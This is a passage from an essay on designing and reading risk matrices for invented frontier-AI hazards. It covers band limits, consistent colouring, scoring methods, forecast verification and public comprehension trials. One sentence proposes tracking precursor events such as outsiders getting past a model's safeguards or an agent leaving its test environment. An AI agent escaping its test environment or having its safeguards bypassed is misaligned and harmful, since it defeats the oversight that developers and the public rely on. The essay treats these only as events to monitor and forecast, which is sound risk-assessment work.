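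For everyone else, using seven bands reduces accuracy only slightly, which is a point in favour of matrices. The position of the band limits also mattered. Both seven-band scales can carry at most 2.81 bits, but the superforecasters lost, on average, more than six times as much accuracy with equal bands as with the official ones, which are narrow near 0 and 100%. This supports likelihood bands that are narrower for rare events, as in the running example, although the researchers didn't test a five-band scale.

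The evidence is weaker for very unlikely events. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% into a single band, the average error across all participants rose by 3.4%, but the median error fell by 0.5%. Under an alternative score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Ordinary forecasters may have been overconfident at the extremes, and rounding may have corrected some of their mistakes. But rounding raised superforecasters' average error in the same range by 86%. A precise estimate of 0.3% for hazard C is therefore useful only if the people who produced it are good at estimating rare events, and a company will seldom have a record that could prove they are.

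Hazards B and C, at 4% and 0.3%, would also share the lowest band on every scale in the study, so a designer can't use the results to estimate how much information is lost by merging them. The average forecast horizon was 76 days, much shorter than the twelve months in the example.

The Brier score is poorly suited to catastrophic hazards. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei explain in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) that it gives equal weight to every probability at which a reader might change a decision. Only a hundredth of that weight falls below 1%, although many decisions about catastrophic hazards depend on probabilities in that range. For a board making such decisions, the loss from rounding could be either much larger or smaller than the 0.7% in the table.

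### When the lost detail doesn't matter

Bands discard nothing that a reader needs if their limits coincide with the points at which the reader's decision changes. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, design a flood-warning matrix for an invented town on this principle. They work out the probability at which officials should issue a warning from the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed flood:

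threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the river rises above four metres, the primary school has to close, and residents consider a missed flood three times as bad as a false alarm. Officials should therefore issue a warning when the probability of a flood that high reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Above six metres, the flood cuts off a third of the town and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 20%. Above three metres, only a causeway floods and the two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 50%.

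The matrix applies three probability limits in each of its three severity columns, so a forecast could cross a limit at nine points. Only three of those crossings change the warning. If the chance of a four-metre flood rises from 26% to 49% and nothing else changes, officials issue the same warning, so they lose nothing by seeing only the band.

The same can happen with hazard B. Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and halves the likelihood of the attack. With a severity of $3 billion, it pays for itself if the likelihood is above 1%. That is the lower limit of band 3, so the board only needs to know that the attack is in band 3. If the safeguard costs $30 million, the threshold rises to 2%, which is inside band 3, so the board needs the estimate itself.

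This works only because the board knows the severity. If it knows only the severity band, $1–10 billion, the likelihood at which the $15 million safeguard starts to pay for itself could be anywhere between 0.3% and 3%. Adding more rows and columns narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it, because expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity. For example, an expected loss of $100 million could mean 5% of $2 billion or 1% of $10 billion. Both points are on the edges of B's cell, so a rule to act above $100 million divides the cell in two.

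The exception is more useful for rules that set a separate limit on each axis. A regulator could forbid a release if the chance of a loss of $10 billion or more is at least 0.2%. Both numbers are band limits in the example, so the regulator could apply the rule from the matrix alone, provided the likelihood refers to losses of that size.

### Several readers, one set of bands

Some theoretical work suggests that a few categories can be enough for one decision-maker. In *Coarse Screening*, Sun and Zhang (2026) model a seller who investigates a buyer before deciding whether to sell and what to charge. The seller never needs more than three categories of buyer, one more than the number of decisions. But the seller can choose categories to suit those decisions, whereas a matrix for a board and a regulator has to suit several people at once. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) notes that the best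 way to coarsen information varies with the decisions people in an organisation have to make.

Four readers of hazard B's likelihood band might have these decisions to make (the thresholds are illustrative):

| Reader | Decision | Changes at | Is "1–5%" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand further safeguards | 1% | Yes |
| Board | Buy the $30 million safeguard | 2% | No |
| Insurer | Exclude such attacks from a policy | 3% | No |
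| Power company | Build a second control room | 10% | Yes |

Only the regulator's threshold falls on a band boundary. The power company can use the band because its threshold is well above 5%, but it would need the estimate if hazard B moved up to the 5–25% band. Losing the estimate matters most when a decision is close, which is also when directors are likely to spend the most time on it.

Five bands have four limits, so the designer could move them to 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% to match the four readers' thresholds. The new limits would not match the thresholds for other hazards. If a $200 million safeguard halved the likelihood of hazard C, it would pay for itself at any likelihood above 0.02%, a tenth of the lowest limit in the current matrix. Even a single reader has a different threshold for each combination of hazard and safeguard, so an exact match with the limits will mostly be luck.

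Adjusting forecasts to fit a shared set of categories can make them worse for people who act at a probability just below a category's upper limit. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issues thunderstorm outlooks in which "possible" means a chance of roughly 10–30%. Meteorologists regularly reduced higher percentage forecasts to just under 30% to keep them consistent with the outlook. Loveday and colleagues compared the adjusted day-ahead forecasts with the automated ones the meteorologists had started from, using data for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The adjusted forecasts were worse for people who would act at a threshold between 22% and 29%. They were as good or better at all other thresholds, partly because the automated system tended to predict too many storms.

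Probabilities matter most to people whose precautions are very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that yields probabilities. The ensemble was worth more to every kind of user. For users at either extreme, the single forecast was worth no more than long-run averages of the weather. The two systems differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing probabilities with categories. A safeguard against hazard C's $2 trillion loss is nearly always cheap by comparison, so hazard C falls at the low-cost extreme.

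### Writing the estimate beside the band

The simplest remedy is to record the estimate and its interval next to each band. For the invented hazards, with invented intervals, the entries might be:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI agent breaks into another company's systems | Band 5: 30% (20–45%) | Band 2: $20 million ($5–80 million) | $6 million |
| B: AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure | Band 3: 4% (0.5–15%) | Band 4: $3 billion ($300 million to $21 billion) | $120 million |
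| C: AI-assisted biological attack | Band 2: 0.3% (0.01–2%) | Band 5: $2 trillion ($50 billion to $10 trillion) | $6 billion |

A director can now see that C's expected loss is fifty times B's and how uncertain both figures are. The team should state in the heading whether the intervals are the range of the experts' answers or, for example, a range the team believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Nobody should multiply the low ends together and the high ends together and present the result as an equally likely range for expected loss, because both figures are much less likely to be at their extremes at once than either is alone. The team needs to simulate the combinations instead.

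Where severity varies a lot, a single average can still leave out too much. Taggart and Wilke ask forecasters to estimate, for each severity column, the likelihood of a loss of at least that size. For hazard B, the estimates could be 4% for any attack, 2% for one costing at least $1 billion and 0.4% for one costing at least $10 billion. With enough columns, the estimates form an exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that losses exceed each amount.

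The usual objection, that such figures look more precise than they are, is strong when the interval is left out, especially for hazard C. But the assessors had to form some view of the likelihood to choose a band, and they don't need to be mathematicians to write it down. In the forecasting tournament, people who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions that were reliable. Friedman and colleagues found no such link with education or numeracy after controlling for forecasting skill.

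Recorded estimates also remain useful if the bands change. If a company moves its severity limits, or a regulator uses different ones, anyone can assign an estimated $3 billion loss to the correct new band, but a team that recorded only "band 4" has to repeat the assessment.

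## Colouring and ranking the cells

Once a hazard is in a cell, most readers look at the cell's colour or score rather than the estimates behind it. The designer usually chooses the colours before anyone assesses the hazards, so a mistake in colouring a cell affects every hazard placed there.

### Who decides where red begins

Most organisations score a cell by multiplying its row and column numbers, as in the New Zealand table, and then colour it according to the score. In a US Army matrix that Wall (2011) reproduces in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, each printed score instead equals 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the severity number. An "almost certain" event of "serious" severity scores 3.8, a "highly likely" catastrophe scores 4.0, and both cells are red. Wall found no explanation for the weights.

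Wall argues that a colour also reflects how much the decision-maker wants to avoid a given loss. Likelihood and severity don't contain that information, so Wall considers the colours meaningless if somebody else chose them. That claim is too strong for a matrix with a published colouring rule, because a reader who disagrees with the rule can apply a different one. Still, Wall's argument suggests that the board or the regulator, not the safety team, should decide whether hazard B, the invented AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure (4%, $3 billion), is red.

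### Rules for a consistent colouring

Cox starts from a modest requirement, weak consistency, under which every risk in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the proofs and shows how much follows from this requirement.

A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose B's cell (1–5%, $1–10 billion) is red and the cell to its left (1–5%, $100 million to $1 billion) is green. A hazard with a 4.9% likelihood and a $990 million severity would then be green, even though its expected loss of about $49 million exceeds the $12 million expected loss of a red hazard at 1.1% and $1.1 billion. The same reversal happens at any shared edge, because a hazard just on the green side can be more likely than one just on the red side. A matrix therefore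 needs at least three colours.

A red cell also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left column if those bands start at zero. The band "under 0.2%" includes a probability of one in a billion. At that probability, the expected loss from a $10 billion event is only $10, which is less than the expected loss from many risks in the green corner.

This second result is awkward for frontier AI. A biological attack as severe as hazard C ($2 trillion) with a likelihood of 0.1% would have an expected loss of $2 billion, yet its cell couldn't be red. The designer can fix this by giving the cell a minimum likelihood and a minimum severity. If its likelihood band covered 0.04–0.2% and its severity band started at $1 trillion, the smallest expected loss in the cell would be $400 million, and the cell could be red.

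Cox adds a rule, called betweenness, that a small increase in both likelihood and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red. Red and green cells therefore can't touch, even at a corner, so no two-by-two matrix can satisfy the rule.

The third rule, consistent colouring, is that risks with the same expected loss should have the same colour as far as possible. No grid can achieve this completely, because these risks lie along a sloping curve, which always cuts through cells with horizontal and vertical edges. Cox therefore applies the rule only to red and green and accepts inconsistencies in the yellow cells.

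If the bands on each axis are equally wide, the three rules together allow only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid colouring, and Krisper reports two for a five-by-five.

The bands in the running example aren't equally wide, but a designer can apply the first two rules directly. The board picks a limit, say an expected loss of $10 million. A cell is red if even its smallest expected loss reaches the limit, green if its largest stays below it, and yellow otherwise:

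| Likelihood | Under $10m | $10–100m | $100m–1bn | $1–10bn | $10bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | Green | Yellow (A) | Red | Red | Red |
| 5–25% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1–5% | Green | Green | Yellow | Red (B) | Red |
| 0.2–1% | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red (C) |
| Under 0.2% | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The cell for 0.2–1% and $100 million to $1 billion is an exception. Its expected losses are always below $10 million, which would make it green, but it touches B's red cell at a corner, so betweenness makes it yellow.

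Taggart and Wilke would object to the two yellow cells in the bottom row. Their weather-warning matrices always give that row the lowest level, because the chance of severe weather is never below "unlikely" and a coloured cell there would mean a permanent warning. A permanent yellow is easier to accept in a board paper because it doesn't require anyone to evacuate. Green would be wrong for these two cells, since some of their hazards have larger expected losses than some hazards in the red cells.

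The colours now agree with the order of the three expected losses, but B and C are both red. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The valid three-by-three colouring does only a little better. If hazards fall evenly across its nine cells, the chance that one of a pair is red and the other green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. In the remaining pairs, the two hazards have the same colour or at least one is yellow.

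The 10% figure counts only comparisons that are certain to be right, so it understates how often the colours rank risks correctly. A red risk will often be larger than a yellow one, even though the colours can't guarantee it. Readers also do better if they look at the cell as well as its colour, since they can reliably compare B's cell with half of the others.

### When a matrix does worse than guessing

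Cox's harshest result concerns hazards that become less likely as they become more severe. Take a two-by-two matrix in which both scales run from 0 to 1 and the bands divide at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both values are in the upper band, "low" if both are in the lower band and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity:

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
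|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and here that point lies in the "low" cell. Every low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is above 0.125. Every medium risk has one value of at least 0.5 and another of at most 0.25, so its product is never above 0.125. The matrix therefore wrongly ranks every medium risk above every low risk, whereas a coin toss would order half of these pairs correctly on average.

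The result depends on the constant, and holds for any value between 0.5 and 1. If likelihood equalled 1.2 minus severity, the risks would be medium or high, and the same matrix would put every pair of one medium and one high risk in the right order. A negative correlation is a reason to check a matrix, but it doesn't by itself make the ratings worse than guesses.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in data on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for how common each infection was. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. The researchers placed the infections on a matrix adapted from Britain's National Health Service and also multiplied each infection's frequency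 by its severity.

The two infections rated medium had larger calculated risks than the ten rated low, so none of the twelve was in the wrong order. But the risks of those rated low covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, although their risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than that of a real virus rated low.

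This mildly supports the matrix. The researchers assigned the severity scores themselves and used them for both the ratings and the calculated risks, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. They also used logarithmic scales on both axes, which many matrices lack.

Likelihood and severity are also negatively correlated across hazards A, B and C, but they don't follow Cox's pattern. From A to C, likelihood falls by a factor of 100 while severity rises by a factor of 100,000, so expected loss rises at each step. A reasonable colouring can reflect that rise, as the table above shows, but multiplying the band numbers can't.

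### Multiplying band numbers

Multiplying each hazard's likelihood band by its severity band gives 5 × 2 = 10 for A (a break-in by an AI agent), 3 × 4 = 12 for B, and 2 × 5 = 10 for C (a biological attack). B ranks first, and A ties with C even though C's expected loss is a thousand times larger.

The band numbers are only ranks. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "low", but people readily do it once the words have become 3 and 1. Any other set of numbers in the same order would describe the bands equally well, and the choice changes the result:

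| Scoring method | A | B | C | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 to 5 and multiply | 10 | 12 | 10 | B |
| Number 5 to 1 and multiply (lowest score is worst) | 4 | 6 | 4 | A and C |
| Number 1 to 5 and add | 7 | 7 | 7 | All equal |
| Number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and multiply | 32 | 32 | 32 | All equal |
| Expected loss | $6 million | $120 million | $6 billion | C |

Reversing the numbering of the bands moves B from the top of the list to the bottom, even though the hazards haven't changed. None of the four scores puts C first by itself.

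Rank reversal is the error of rating the smaller of two risks above the larger. Krisper repeats Cox's example, which uses the American military standard 882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. The ounce counts as "negligible" and the ten pounds as at least "marginal", so the first machine is rated medium risk and the second high. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The top frequency band has no upper limit, so hourly and weekly spills get the same frequency rating. A matrix for AI hazards could produce the same error with small break-ins by AI agents if they became routine.

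### Adding logarithms

A better score is available because the bands in the running example grow by constant factors. Moving up one band multiplies likelihood by about five or severity by ten. Expected loss is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The score should therefore add the band numbers, each weighted by the logarithm of its scale's step. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7 and that of 10 is 1, which gives:

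score = 0.7 × likelihood band + 1 × severity band

The score also needs the extra severity bands suggested earlier for losses above $10 billion, which put C in the seventh band:

| Hazard | Likelihood band | Severity band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2.1 + 4 = 6.1 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 1.4 + 7 = 8.4 |

The order is now correct. The weights alone would have corrected it, but with five severity bands, C would have scored 6.4 and looked hardly worse than B.

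One point on this scale represents a tenfold difference in expected loss. The scores imply that C is about 200 times as large as B, rather than the 50 times given by the original estimates, because they don't reflect where each hazard lies within its bands. Most cells cover a factor of 50 in expected loss, or 1.7 points, so two hazards whose scores differ by less than that could be in either order. C is certainly larger than B, but B, at 6.1, may not be larger than A, at 5.5.

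The weights 0.7 and 1 are in nearly the same ratio as the US Army's 0.4 and 0.6, apparently by coincidence. Here the widths of the bands justify the weights, so changing the bands would require changing the weights too.

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposed logarithmic axes to reduce some of the matrix's limitations, chiefly range compression. Vatanpour and colleagues quote Levine's concession that matrices remain "often uninformative and occasionally misleading" for negatively correlated hazards. A team that has the original estimates should multiply them. The logarithmic score is useful mainly for old assessments or other companies' filings that recorded only the bands.

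### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Many published matrices break these rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. After they removed papers from before 2000 and repeated examples, thirty papers remained that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one.

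All thirty broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight had matrices in which a yellow cell could contain a larger expected loss than the red cells. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a yellow cell containing a 5% chance of losing $250 million, an expected loss of $12.5 million. The red cells contain expected losses from $450,000 to $11.25 million, so a company that followed the colours would deal with all of those smaller risks first.

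Their main example comes from a paper on drilling, with six bands on each axis:

| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Score with the numbering reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The blowout is the lowest priority under the usual numbering but comes first when the numbering is reversed, so that a low score means a high risk. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary from the engineers' society, five of the thirty papers numbered their bands in descending order and the rest used ascending order. Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks under most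 scoring schemes.

The drilling matrix shows extreme range compression. It puts a blowout that costs $21 million in the same band as one that costs $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo disaster. Aviation has a similar problem with deaths. Wolters Kluwer points out that the International Civil Aviation Organization's example severity table has no separate category for accidents that kill one or two people, so they are grouped with mass casualties.

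Assessors make the compression worse when they avoid the ends of a scale, a habit known as centering. The risk consultant Douglas Hubbard analysed IT projects and found that 75% of the scores were 3 or 4. In *Risk matrix input data biases*, Smith and colleagues (2009) found that likelihood ratings in matrices from industry clustered in a similar way, and that assessors tended to rate severity too high. If three-quarters of a company's hazards have one of two scores on each axis, most of the hazards will fall in the same four cells.

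The thirty papers come from one industry, and Thomas and colleagues selected papers that praised the method, so they aren't a random sample of how companies use matrices. The review shows that published advice was often mathematically wrong, but it doesn't measure how many bad decisions resulted.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements behind them, but he didn't call for abolishing them. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning them wholesale and would use a matrix to inform a decision but not to determine it. In 2015, Duijm recommended designing matrices so that ratings always increase with likelihood and severity.

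Talbot (2023), a security risk consultant, makes the fullest defence of the method in *Yet another article about risk matrices*. He argues that critics have mostly tested badly designed matrices and then blamed the method. He says the drilling example is too vague for any tool to rate well, because "blowout" could cover many causes and kinds of harm. He regards multiplying the scores as a mistake that organisations can easily correct.

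Talbot is largely right about the scores. The logarithmic version ranks A, B and C correctly, and the coloured table satisfies weak consistency. Clearer scenarios would also help, but not enough, because multiplied scores misrank A, B and C even when the estimates are exact. No redesign can remove the differences between risks in the same cell. Talbot defends matrices, but his own example shows range compression, with five hypothetical risks all rated medium although their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. It also shows rank reversal, since another risk is rated high with an expected loss of only $90,000.

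Talbot has a plausible explanation for centering. A company that faced a likely catastrophe would already have acted or gone out of business, and nobody records unlikely, minor risks, so most of the remaining risks really are in the middle. This may be true of an established firm's ordinary risks, but it is less convincing for frontier AI developers, whose worst hazards are new and may belong in the corners. Even where it is true, the reader still has to choose among many hazards with the same rating.

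He also says that negatively correlated hazards are a challenge for every method. They can be hard to estimate, but in Cox's example the estimates are exact, and multiplying them ranks the hazards correctly while the matrix does not.

Talbot's best argument is that more work follows the rating. Under ISO 31000, a company evaluates its risks in a separate step before deciding how to spend money, so the colour alone shouldn't determine the budget. He would also combine a long list of hazards into twenty or thirty before plotting them, then examine each one using threat assessments and other evidence. A competent safety team can work around a matrix's flaws this way, but a director who receives only the finished matrix would need the rest of the team's work to do the same.

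Others defend the matrix as a way to communicate. The UK Ministry of Defence values it for bringing the main risks to senior managers without overwhelming them with detail. When Bratvold presented the petroleum review, members of the audience made a similar point, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He replied that matrices lead to "the wrong conversation". Mathematics can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what readers understand and do.

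There is little evidence on whether risk matrices help or harm results. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Talbot points out that many successful organisations use them, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often, and he found no research that linked matrices to an organisation's survival.

### Checking ratings against what happens

Weather forecasters can test a matrix more easily because they soon find out whether the storm arrived. Taggart and Wilke treat the matrix as a rule for issuing forecasts. For each severity column, the forecaster picks the likelihood band for an event at least that severe. The highest warning level among the chosen cells becomes the public warning.

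Defining columns as "at least" a given severity prevents a smaller threat from triggering a warning when a larger one does not. Suppose a weather service issues a yellow warning when any column reaches 10%, and its columns are "moderate", "severe" and "extreme". A forecaster who gives each column 9% would issue no warning, despite a 27% chance of at least moderate weather. A forecaster who gives 11% to moderate weather and nothing to the rest would issue one for a much smaller threat. If the first column instead means "moderate or worse", the first forecaster enters 27% there and issues a warning too.

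Taggart and Wilke then score the forecasts. They treat each limit between two likelihood bands as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of a flood above six metres is at least 20%. A forecaster who says yes when no flood comes gets a penalty of 0.2, and one who says no before a flood gets 0.8. A correct answer gets no penalty. The total is the sum of the penalties for every limit in every column, with extra weight on the limits that matter most. Forecasters get the best average score under this rule by choosing the band they believe is right.

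To test the score, Taggart and Wilke simulated a million days of temperatures and six forecasters. The forecaster who had the best information and followed the rules averaged a penalty of 0.066. Two others had the same information, but one warned too readily and the other too reluctantly, and both averaged about 0.069. A forecaster who never warned averaged 0.418. Taggart and Wilke argue that multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't reward honest forecasts in this way, which they see as the essence of Cox's criticism.

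They believe the framework suits any field in which the matrix is an adequate model of risk. For AI, it would work much better for some hazards than for others. Suppose the true chance that hazard B occurs and costs at least $1 billion is 2% a year. One company files the correct band, and another files the lowest band to look safer. With equal weights on the four band limits in the running example, their penalties for that column would be:

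| Band filed | Penalty if no attack | Penalty if an attack occurs | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 0.012 | 1.70 | 0.046 |
| Under 0.2% | 0 | 3.69 | 0.074 |

The honest company scores better on average, but the other company scores better in 49 years out of 50. A regulator would typically wait more than three centuries for a first result on hazard C, at 0.3% a year, but could get useful evidence on hazard A, at 30%, within a few years.

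Combining results from many companies would make it faster to check risk ratings against outcomes, but the gain is smaller than it seems. If twenty developers all rate the chance of an attack that uses anyone's model, they are forecasting the same event. It is better to score forecasts of the more common events that precede rare ones, such as whether outsiders will get past a new model's safeguards within three months or whether an agent will leave its test environment. A team that forecasts these well deserves some trust when it estimates the chance of rare events, though it may still get those wrong.

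The check also needs complete records and bands with numerical limits. Every incident a company fails to notice counts as a correct forecast that nothing would happen, which rewards the companies with the worst monitoring. Bands defined in words are hard to score. The UK Met Office describes the expected effects of bad weather mostly in words, and Taggart and Wilke report that it checks its warnings only subjectively and that a recent attempt at a more objective check ran into difficulties.

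## How non-specialists read a matrix

A matrix with well-chosen bands and consistent colours can still fail if directors misread it. Sutherland and colleagues, a team based mainly at Cambridge University's centre for risk communication, tested how well members of the British public read matrices in two randomised online trials. They labelled flood risks with letters instead of names so that participants' ideas about a particular kind of flood wouldn't affect their answers.

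### A grid against a paragraph

In the first trial, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose rows and columns widened towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. Each matrix axis had five bands, and the instructions explained that each band stood for a likelihood or severity five times that of the band below.

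Participants could mostly find a risk's position. On eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, each group averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 correct answers. They did much worse on 18 questions about the size of differences, such as how many times more likely one risk was than another, or which of two risks to reduce with a limited budget:

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
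| Matrix with growing cells | 7.75 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Paragraph of text | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |

Only people given the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those given the text, and the difference was about half a question. Someone who guessed every time would average five correct answers out of 18, because six questions offered six answers and the other twelve offered three. People given the standard matrix averaged fewer than eight.

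The comparison may be unfair to matrices, because nobody had to read about more than two risks at once. A paragraph can easily describe two risks, but describing twenty would take a page or more, and a grid might then help. For a board paper about two or three AI hazards, these results give little reason to prefer a standard matrix to a few clear sentences.

### Labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625

For the second trial, Sutherland and colleagues recruited 1,273 new participants and dropped the square cells. They labelled the bands either 1 to 5 or 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, so that the labels grew as fast as the risks. They also put the meaning of each band either in a separate legend or directly on the axes (for the text, in the sentence itself). These were the average scores on the 18 harder questions:

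| Band labels | Meaning of the bands | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | In a legend | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | On the axes | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | In a legend | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | On the axes | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the average number of correct answers from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either trial. This roughly doubled the margin over guessing, but people still answered only 58% of the questions correctly.

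Both groups had read that each band was five times the one below, but the group that saw labels of 1 to 5 had to remember this, while the other group could see it in the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. If one risk falls from the top likelihood band to the next, and another falls from the middle band to the one below, both fall by one on the 1 to 5 scale. With the other labels, the first falls by 500 (from 625 to 125) and the second by 20 (from 25 to 5), which correctly suggests that the first fall is 25 times as large in percentage points. Some participants may have reasonably thought in ratios instead and called two such falls equal.

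The new labels also made the "how many times" questions easy, because a reader could divide one label by the other. With those questions excluded, the improvement was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

The labels mattered more than the grid. People who read text with the larger labels and a separate legend scored 10.91 on average, about as high as those given the best matrix.

In the running example, the likelihood labels can be 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The severity bands grow tenfold, so their labels can be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A reader who multiplies them gets the invented hazards in the right order:

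| Hazard | With labels of 1 to 5 | With proportional labels |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI agent breaks into another company's systems | 10 | 625 × 10 = 6,250 |
| B: AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure | 12 | 25 × 1,000 = 25,000 |
| C: AI-assisted biological attack | 10 | 5 × 10,000 = 50,000 |

C still looks only twice as large as B. With the extra severity bands suggested earlier, C would have a severity label of 1,000,000 and a product of 5 million.

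The improvement may be smaller on an AI matrix with dollar ranges. In the trials, the labels were the only numbers on the severity axis, which otherwise had only words such as "moderate". A reader who sees "$100 million to under $1 billion" followed by "$1 billion to under $10 billion" already has a strong hint that severity grows tenfold.

Proportional labels suit only bands that grow by a constant factor, so they don't suit bands defined in words. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is. A heading such as "relative likelihood" might stop a director from mistaking 625 for a count, though none of the trials tested such a heading.

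Participants who saw the larger labels did slightly worse on the basic questions, averaging 4.67 out of 6 compared with 4.81, possibly because they were less used to such labels. Of all participants, 42% preferred the labels 1 to 5 and 35% preferred the larger numbers, but those who had just worked with the larger numbers split evenly. A company therefore wouldn't learn much about which version its directors understand by asking which one they prefer.

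### Cell size, legends and wording

The evidence for growing cells is weak. They did better than text in the first trial but did not significantly outperform the standard matrix in either trial. The British government used growing cells in its 2020 National Risk Register. But the matrix on the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page labels both axes with the numbers 1 to 5, which participants found harder to use.

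Defining the bands on the axes instead of in a legend made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help people who were given a matrix and hinder those given text, perhaps because the extra numbers made the sentences long and dense. The climate-report experiments described earlier also support putting a number right beside the word it explains, which on a matrix only requires more space.

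Frequencies are easier to compare if they share a denominator. Hazards A, B and C seem to grow more likely when their frequencies are written as "1 in 3", "1 in 25" and "1 in 333", because the numbers get bigger. Writing them as "300, 40 and 3 in 1,000" avoids the problem. Pighin (2023) found that people were more inclined to avoid a gamble when its chance of loss was written as "1 in X", even if the gamble was the better choice on average. The effect disappeared when the gamble's advantage was larger.

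Sutherland and colleagues switched from "1 in X" frequencies to a fixed denominator of 500 between their two trials. People given the standard matrix with 1 to 5 labels and a legend scored an average of 7.60 in both. The two groups weren't randomised against each other, and most of the questions didn't depend on the frequencies, so this is only a hint that the frequency format matters less than the labels.

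Band labels can also confuse people. In the flood trials, "limited" was the lowest severity band and "minor" the next, while the UK register uses the same words in the opposite order. Jensen and colleagues asked undergraduates and 37 people with experience in safety-related work to rate such terms from 0 to 100. Both groups gave "minor", "moderate" and "catastrophic" similar ratings, but their median ratings for "major damage" differed by 16 points. Jensen and colleagues recommend leaving out terms that readers rate this differently. All the respondents were taking university courses, so directors might rate the words differently.

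### Reducing severity or likelihood

Sutherland and colleagues also asked participants whether a local government should lower a flood risk by one band of likelihood or one band of severity, if both cost the same. Participants slightly preferred to reduce severity, choosing it about 55% of the time in the first trial and 54% in the second. None of the formats changed this preference.

The preference is reasonable, because either move on the flood matrix divides the expected loss by five, and someone who particularly dreads disasters has a reason to make them smaller rather than less likely.

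In the running example, a safeguard that divided hazard B's severity by ten would save $108 million a year, while one that divided its likelihood by five would save $96 million. A director who counted cells would treat the two safeguards as equally good, because each moves the hazard the same number of cells.

### What colour does to decisions

*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet for a general audience by Sutherland and Protopopescu, summarises studies of colour in risk matrices that Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman published in 2023. When people decided which risk to reduce, they were biased towards reductions that changed a risk's colour. This bias was most common among highly numerate people. The leaflet recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform readers rather than persuade them.

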